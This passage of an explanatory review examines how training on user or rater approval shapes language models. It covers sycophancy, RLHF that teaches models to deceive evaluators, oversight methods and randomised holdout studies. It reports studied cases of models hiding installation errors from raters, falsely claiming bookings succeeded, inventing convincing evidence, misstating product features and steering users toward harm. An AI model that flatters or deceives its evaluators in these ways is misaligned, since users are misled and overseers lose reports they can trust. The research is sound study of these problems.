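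Outside rating removes this incentive because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share, such as a tendency to believe a persuasive wrong answer, but it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues note that this protection fails when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early training data. The model can then learn about its judge from the conversation.

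The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm while still training on user feedback. The first was to mix in existing datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Even when these supplied up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly decreased. One likely reason is that the added data covered other conversations, so users' ratings remained the main evidence about what to say in therapy. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the remaining harm harder to detect.

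They also had another language model veto conversations it considered harmful before the chatbot trained on them. They tried four methods: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no method was consistently best. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to recognise as harmful.

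In the therapy conversations, the judge detected the harm and removed a large share of them. The chatbot still learned from borderline cases that passed, and went on to produce answers the judge would have rejected. Because a veto only removes conversations from training, users' ratings still determine which of the remaining answers the chatbot learns to prefer, and it keeps moving towards answers that users reward and the judge allows.

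Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Harmful behaviour also appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters, though again only with simulated users.

### People in a dispute and people outside it

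*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare real people's ratings with outsiders' judgments. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but eleven language models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

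The Decoder describes a case in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

The researchers then measured how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a conflict that Reddit users had judged. They read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict, without knowing what that verdict was. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The figures show how much a flattering answer changed their ratings, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7:

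| Change caused by flattery | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

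A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships. The flattering answers also made the evaluators more convinced that they had behaved well. The experiments don't show that this change caused the higher ratings, since people may simply enjoy agreement.

Participants who believed an answer came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the answer affected both groups' judgment equally. People who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more strongly.

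The comparison with Reddit has limits. Reddit users judged the person's behaviour, while participants rated the answer about it, and an answer can be badly written even if its verdict is right. The researchers also chose conflicts in which GPT-4o and Reddit had disagreed. But judgments from online crowdworkers supported the main finding that models approve too readily, so that finding doesn't depend entirely on Reddit's standards.

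The live chats provide weaker evidence that users prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the study). No outsider had judged these real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to reject the chatbot's criticism.

The people who imagined somebody else's conflict were paid strangers with no stake in it, much like outside raters. They still preferred the flattering answer when the researchers asked them to take the user's role in the conversation. This suggests that hiring strangers is not enough to prevent this preference, and that the instructions they receive also matter.

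### Do paid raters reward agreement too?

The idea that ordinary RLHF teaches sycophancy predates the GPT-4o episode. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and reported that preference models sometimes reward it. The usual explanation became that a model trained on people's approval learns to agree with them, whether or not those people are its users.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three datasets of human judgments. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Without the second judgment, an answer agreeing that Paris is in France would seem sycophantic. In one check, the grader matched the researchers' majority verdict on about 92% of examples.

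| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

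Among pairs of answers that differed in agreement, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If nothing else about the answers mattered, the reward-model formula would convert these win rates into a bonus for agreement of roughly 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10 points, respectively. Although the bonus is small, reinforcement learning can optimize for it in every answer a model gives.

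Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where users deserved it. When the user made a false or unjustified moral claim, the chance that the preferred answer agreed more, minus the chance that it agreed less, was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but 3.4 in HH-RLHF. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

The overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes claims among Chatbot Arena's users, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. This is consistent with people finding criticism harder to accept when the matter is their own, but the data can't establish the reason because the three datasets contain different conversations, answers and instructions. A cleaner test would be to show the same answers to the users who asked for them and to outside raters.

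Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can contain a signal for sycophancy, depending on who judges, what they see and what they are instructed to do. They recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking the balance of the data before training. If most claims in a dataset are true, raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach the model to agree in general.

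### Sycophancy from other parts of training

Changing the judges can remove sycophancy only if training on judgments caused it. Recent studies have looked for its origin by comparing *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. *Pretraining* on text produces a *base model*, and *post-training* then usually adds supervised fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences.

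Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. They separated how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand:

push = (lead before the claim) − (lead after the claim)

The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. A claim with a push of 1.5 can overturn an answer that leads by 1 but not one that leads by 2. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be as open to influence as other models, only more confident.

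Every base model already gave weight to users' claims, and more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This is partly reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. When a user objected without giving a reason, as in "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. This included checkpoints that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so the behaviour can appear before a model trains on preferences. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may still carry people's preferences indirectly, because developers often take them from existing models.

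Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models and found that yielding usually began even earlier. They gave each model a short moral story and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. In one story, somebody bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the planted verdict is "wrong". The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the verdict changed after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

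In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, post-training as a whole typically changed the difference by only about 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down.

The two studies disagree about whether base models give in under pressure, perhaps because they tested different things. Yao and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly by itself. Huang and Cai had models defend verdicts written by someone else, including wrong ones, which a model should abandon.

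Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives in on. For one model, Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting this pattern, while a model built from the same base by another route removed only 19%. If a developer replaced users with outside raters, the model might therefore start giving in on different questions even though its average sycophancy score stayed the same.

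Training a model to sound warm can increase sycophancy even when nobody rates its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while aiming to keep their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as before or better. Raters who reward warmth could therefore make a model agree with more false claims, even if they never reward agreement. The cheerful tone that Meta's users rewarded may carry the same risk, though Meta's experiment did not test for it.

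Automated judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised them. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rules that played those values down. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

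A larger effect appeared after training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Outside raters who never see the user's profile would miss this, because they would be judging answers the model gives without that profile.

### What developers disclose

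Real systems combine both kinds of feedback, but the available descriptions leave out much of the detail. OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it used thumbs data alongside other signals, but did not say who or what supplied the main reward signal, or how much weight each signal had. In the Meta paper, users supplied the hearts, annotators supplied the helpfulness and safety comparisons, and the weights are public. But those weights come from an experiment and may not match the ones in Meta's current products. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the exact post-training methods behind commercial models as varied and opaque.

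To judge how much influence users have, readers need to know how heavily each source of reward is weighted as well as which sources are used. In Meta's tests, all three versions used the same annotator data, but raising the weight on users' heart reactions from 0.1 to 0.3 quadrupled the loss in helpfulness.

User feedback can also affect a model trained only on outside raters' judgments if developers consult that feedback before a release, as OpenAI did. The Meta researchers recommend using predicted hearts, along with other checks, to block models that users would like less.

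## How do outside raters come to reward the wrong behaviour?

Suppose Alice asks a model for a week of meals costing no more than £50, and an outside rater compares two of its plans, both of which cost £65. In the first, the model says the total is £48. If the rater doesn't add up the prices, the model has misled them about what it did. In the second, the model admits that the total is £65 and argues that cheap food is a false economy. If the rater accepts this, the model has changed the standard they judge by.

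Hiring an outside rater removed the model's reward for soothing or flattering Alice, but the model still gains from whatever makes the rater approve. An argument that a rater accepts may also affect how they judge later answers. Because rating is a job, raters' verdicts depend on pay, deadlines and whoever hires them.

### An error the rater never sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an agent did. In its main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The agent can let the log record any error, or add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace.

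The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points. Suppose hiding the failure loses 1 more, and CUDA installs successfully half the time. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives the log −2. A log with a visible error gets −4.

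| After installing the driver, the agent | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's judgments teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the rater suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these numbers, logging errors openly earns more reward than hiding them only if the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

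Too much suspicion causes a different problem, because it rewards the agent for attempts that will probably fail. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the result averages −2.5, so the agent tries it just to show that it is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if any given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, and training favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy has at least one of these faults.

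Developers could correct for the rater's limited view if they knew what the rater believed on seeing each log. Adding those beliefs to the reward-learning formula produced the best policy in three of four simulated tests, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining test, which used the numbers in the table above, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from the rater's comparisons how much the rater values each kind of success. Real raters' beliefs also differ from person to person and would be hard to specify.

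### Convincing mistakes under a time limit

Even a rater who can see everything may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

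| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In a pilot study, raters had written only two or three simple tests per program, and faulty programs often passed them. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs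 than on those written before training, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. If they are right, the original study still shows that some wrong outputs fool raters under time pressure, but not that ordinary RLHF tends to produce such outputs.

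Later experiments found a similar pattern by other methods. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common in the paper's marketplace test. For *RLHS*, which used another shopping simulation, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on ratings that a larger language model gave straight after each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but shoppers ended up with worse purchases. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

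### Would trained raters resist persuasion?

Much more capable models than these are now better than experts at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 across the experiments, moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

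The experts in this study did the persuading, so the study did not test whether expert judges would resist persuasion better than ordinary participants. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, while a model in training would have to learn persuasion from its reward. But the study suggests where a rater might be vulnerable.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed participants' opinions, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A rater who judges by general impression may therefore reward a model for making more claims, whether or not they are true.

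The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). These figures don't measure the total effect of talking to an AI, so they are only indirect evidence about how much knowledge protects people.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human limits, it did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. Developers could similarly cap the length of the answers raters compare, though this would penalise answers that need to be long.

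The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A single persuasive answer may therefore do little lasting harm to a rater's judgment. But the study did not examine people who read the same model's answers every working day.

### Pay, speed and borrowed opinions

Wen and colleagues knew the right answers in the reading task, so they could pay $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Most comparisons of chatbot answers have no answer key, so an employer can pay only for time or for the number of verdicts. Suppose the rate is $1 per comparison. A rater who skims each one for two minutes earns $30 an hour, while a rater who checks each one for ten minutes earns $6. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to skim, but a daily quota can restore it.

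Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed ratings in the PRISM dataset and found that identical content had received scores across the entire scale. Raters may have no view about a routine greeting or a plain factual reply. The paper suggests repeating questions to find the ones that people answer inconsistently, and randomising the order of answers to measure how much order matters.

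Raters may also adopt an AI's opinions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelling ambiguous material drifted towards a language model's suggestions. The study didn't test experts, who might disagree more readily. Some projects still let raters consult AI. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models, could use search engines and language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. This should help them catch factual errors. But if a rater consults a model closely related to the one being trained, both models may make the same mistake, and the rater's approval is then not an independent check.

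The same project prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide between. This makes the data cleaner but gives the reward model less evidence about questions on which people disagree.

Even careful, honest raters can have different preferences from the people they represent. Suppose 70% of raters prefer brief answers but only 40% of users do. If the answers differ only in length, a reward model fitted with the standard formula would add 0.85 points for brevity when trained on the raters' choices, but subtract 0.41 when trained on the users' choices. Collecting more data from the same raters would make the estimate of their preference more precise without bringing it closer to the users' preference.

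Raters who match users in age, sex and politics may still judge answers differently from them, since Park and colleagues found that such details reveal little about an individual's opinions. Developers can check for this difference more directly by asking a random sample of users to judge some of the same answers, though using the product may already have changed those users.

### What auditors in Gujarat reported

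The developer usually chooses the raters, pays them and writes their instructions. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much this matters. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with a reformed one over two years.

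The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a development evaluation organisation. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

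Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants then cut their pollution. The auditors were outsiders under both systems, so being separate from the plant was not enough to make their reports honest. Because Duflo and colleagues changed several terms together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecking or the bonus.

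Unlike a polluter, a developer usually wants accurate verdicts during training, because flattering ones would produce a worse model. The conflict of interest grows when the same ratings help to justify a release, as users' approval did for GPT-4o's sycophantic update, or appear in advertising. A rating company that wants its contract renewed may also be inclined to give the verdicts its client welcomes.

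Developers could copy the reform by having an independent body assign raters at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. Rechecking is most useful when the question has a right answer, such as the level of emissions or the price of Alice's groceries. If raters assess whether Nadia's therapy assistant is helping her, a second rating shows only whether two raters agree. A bonus for agreement would encourage raters to guess what most others will choose.

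### Rating after the outcome

A rater who scores advice as soon as they read it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, removes the guess by showing the rater a simulated outcome before they give a score. For example, after a shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy, a separate model simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

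During training, a language model replaced the human shoppers and raters. The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after any buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
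| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the third row, buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores more the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

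Shopping suits this method because a product either has a feature or lacks it. The effects of a diet are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, lengthy situations would need more adaptive simulations. The chatbot can't persuade the simulator to give a better forecast, but training could still favour recommendations whose results the simulator consistently overrates. Hindsight also doesn't settle questions of value, since a rater who sees Bob happily reading conspiracy theories a year later still has to decide whether his happiness counts in the agent's favour.

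Waiting for the real outcome would avoid errors in the simulation. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 gives an idea of how much a verdict can change once people know what happened, though those participants were shopping in an experiment and learned the result within one session. Over several months, an outside rater would also have to rely on Alice's own account of her diet, and the assistant may have influenced that account. Receipts or blood tests would be less open to that influence, but few chatbot requests leave such records.

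### Experts, panels and AI assistance

More time and expertise address the weaknesses that Wen and colleagues studied. The answer key for their reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead of on imitations of hurried human judgment, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The doubts about the code weaken this evidence. Expert judgment without time limits is too expensive for large-scale training, so developers might have to use it only on a sample of outputs.

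A panel of raters, like an average over simulated people, corrects only mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose five raters make mistakes independently and the majority decides. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the panel is wrong about 16% of the time. If each is wrong 58.5% of the time, as in the worst reading condition, the panel is wrong about 66% of the time. Real raters also don't make mistakes independently. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, did worse on outputs from the trained models, so most of them seem to have been vulnerable to those outputs.

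Another approach is to keep using unreliable verdicts but tell the model how unreliable they are. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to check simple sums, with rewards that often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each training example described how suggestible its evaluator was. The researchers then asked the model to answer for a strict evaluator, a kind absent from its training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. Outside such a test, developers would have to know how suggestible each rater was, and raters are unlikely to report that the model has persuaded them.

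AI systems can also help raters check an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares judges who see only the answer, judges who hear the model defend it, and judges who also hear a critic, and finds that the critic helps. Human judges have been harder to help. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants considered an AI system's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. In another, participants researched GPT-4's claims online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give useful help to judges who know that a system is usually right.

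A critic helps most when it can find errors the judge would miss, and this becomes harder as the model under review improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

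## What can a randomised holdout group show about a system's influence?

Developers can use a *holdout group* to learn whether months of using a product have changed its users. They choose some people at random, keep them off the system or one of its features, and later compare their preferences, beliefs or behaviour with everyone else's. This is the main practical way to find out what similar people would have wanted without the product. A critic can help a rater judge an answer, but it can't help them judge whether the product has changed its users over time.

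### What random assignment identifies

Suppose a company wants to know whether an assistant like Alice's makes people care less about healthy eating. It can decide by lottery who gets access, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. A later difference too large to be chance must then come from the assistant. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who choose a diet assistant probably already care more about their diet.

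Each person i has two possible answers to a later survey question: Yᵢ(1) if they have access and Yᵢ(0) if they do not. The company wants the average effect,

τ = average of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

and estimates it by

(average answer with access) − (average answer in the holdout group)

Nobody can observe both the answer a person gives after exposure to the system and the answer the same person would have given without it. But because people are assigned to the two groups at random, each group's average answer is an unbiased estimate of what the average would be if everyone were in that group. The holdout group provides in practice the baseline that the inaction policy provides in theory, without requiring a model of how people form their views.

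The company has to compare the holdout group with everyone it assigned to have access to the assistant, including people who ignored the assistant. If it compared the holdout group with only the active users, it would again be comparing people who had no choice with people who chose to use the assistant.

A group average can't show what any one person would have wanted without the assistant. Suppose half of each group prefers to spend evenings alone. The assistant may have changed nobody's preference, or it may have reversed every user's, since both would produce the same figures. Comparing the spread of answers would reveal an assistant that pushed people to opposite extremes, but not one that made them swap preferences. Researchers can also compare people who resembled Nadia before the random assignment, but this gives an average for people like her and doesn't show what Nadia herself would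 have wanted.

Like the definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use, the comparison also can't tell teaching from manipulation.

### How many people to hold out

Researchers usually measure an effect on attitudes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's attitudes differ. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to the 52nd.

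Let σ be the standard deviation, d the effect measured in those units and n the number of people in the holdout group. If the group with access is far larger, nearly all the sampling error comes from the holdout group, and the standard error of the difference is about σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

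dσ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n, so n = 2.8²/d² = 7.84/d²

| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in the holdout group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 0.01 | 78,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. If the two groups are the same size, each needs twice as many people as the table gives.

Effects this small do occur. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment in which randomly chosen people deactivated their Facebook accounts during the 2022 French presidential election. The paper combines the result with earlier studies and estimates that deactivation raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

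A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it. Suppose a real chatbot shifted such a group by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 78,400 people. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users from information recorded before random assignment, they would need only about 32 of them, and a holdout group of 1,600 should contain that many. They would have to name the subgroup in advance, because anyone who tests 20 subgroups with no real effect should expect one to look significant by chance.

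### Twitter's unranked timelines

In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order the posts on its home timeline. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. It assigned accounts created later at random in the same way. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% that had the ranked timeline.

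The researchers measured *amplification*, which is how much more likely people with ranked timelines were to see a given set of posts than people in the holdout group. At 0%, both groups are equally likely to see the posts, and at 100% the ranked group is twice as likely. Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified posts by Canada's Liberal legislators by 43% and those by its Conservatives by 167%. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left in six of the seven countries studied. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

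These are effects on what people saw. They don't show whether anyone's politics changed as a result. Finding that out would take a survey of both groups.

Members of the holdout group still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, and they read posts that people with ranked timelines had passed on. Huszár and colleagues expect this contact between the groups to make them more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. The ranking system also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve it.

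### Same ads, different histories

When two groups see different products, a difference in their behaviour may come from the products or from lasting changes in the people. Researchers at Google needed to separate these to find out whether people learn to ignore search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they did it:

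1. They randomly assigned browser cookies, which stood in for users, to two groups. For about three months, one group saw the usual ads, A, and the other saw a changed version, B.
2. They then showed both groups the same ads. They call this the *post-period*.
3. Any difference in clicks during the post-period had to come from what the groups had seen earlier.

The drawback is that this design gives no results until the end. To follow changes as they happened, the researchers added a group whose members each saw B for only one day. They drew new members every day from a large pool that normally saw A. On any day, this group and the long-term B group saw the same version but had different histories.

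Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove these shifts. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

The same method could show whether an assistant has changed its evaluators. Researchers would give the same set of meal plans to people who had used the assistant for a year and to a holdout group, without saying where the plans came from. If the users rated fast food more highly than the holdout group did, the assistant would have changed their standards. Each group's satisfaction with its own meals could not show this, because the two groups might be rating different food.

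### Nine years of Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to ask whether ads make Facebook less valuable to people. In slides with the same title, Collis explains that platforms running thousands of tests keep holdout groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

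In 2022, the researchers offered users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted later received the real offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly. They estimated from 53,083 responses that the median user would want $31.95 to leave if they saw no ads and $31.04 if they saw ads.

The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with ads lowering the median value of Facebook by up to $3.06 a month or raising it by up to $1.25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the smallest difference they could reliably have detected by multiplying the standard error by 2.8, the same multiplier as in the sample-size formula. It was $3.18 a month, about a tenth of what people said Facebook was worth to them.

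This is good evidence that ads do not greatly affect how much people value Facebook, but it doesn't show that ads left people unchanged. Each group valued its own version of Facebook by its own standards. If people who see ads every day get used to them, they may value Facebook as highly as people who see none. A post-period in which the holdout group also saw ads would help, because people who had not been seeing ads might dislike them when they first appeared.

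### The election experiments and the feed that changed

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But over three months, their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the usual feed.

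*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result from a related experiment. For 23,377 users, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook's ranked feed was atypical at the time. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the emergency changes may have been in force.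 They argue that these changes could explain much of the difference between the two feeds.

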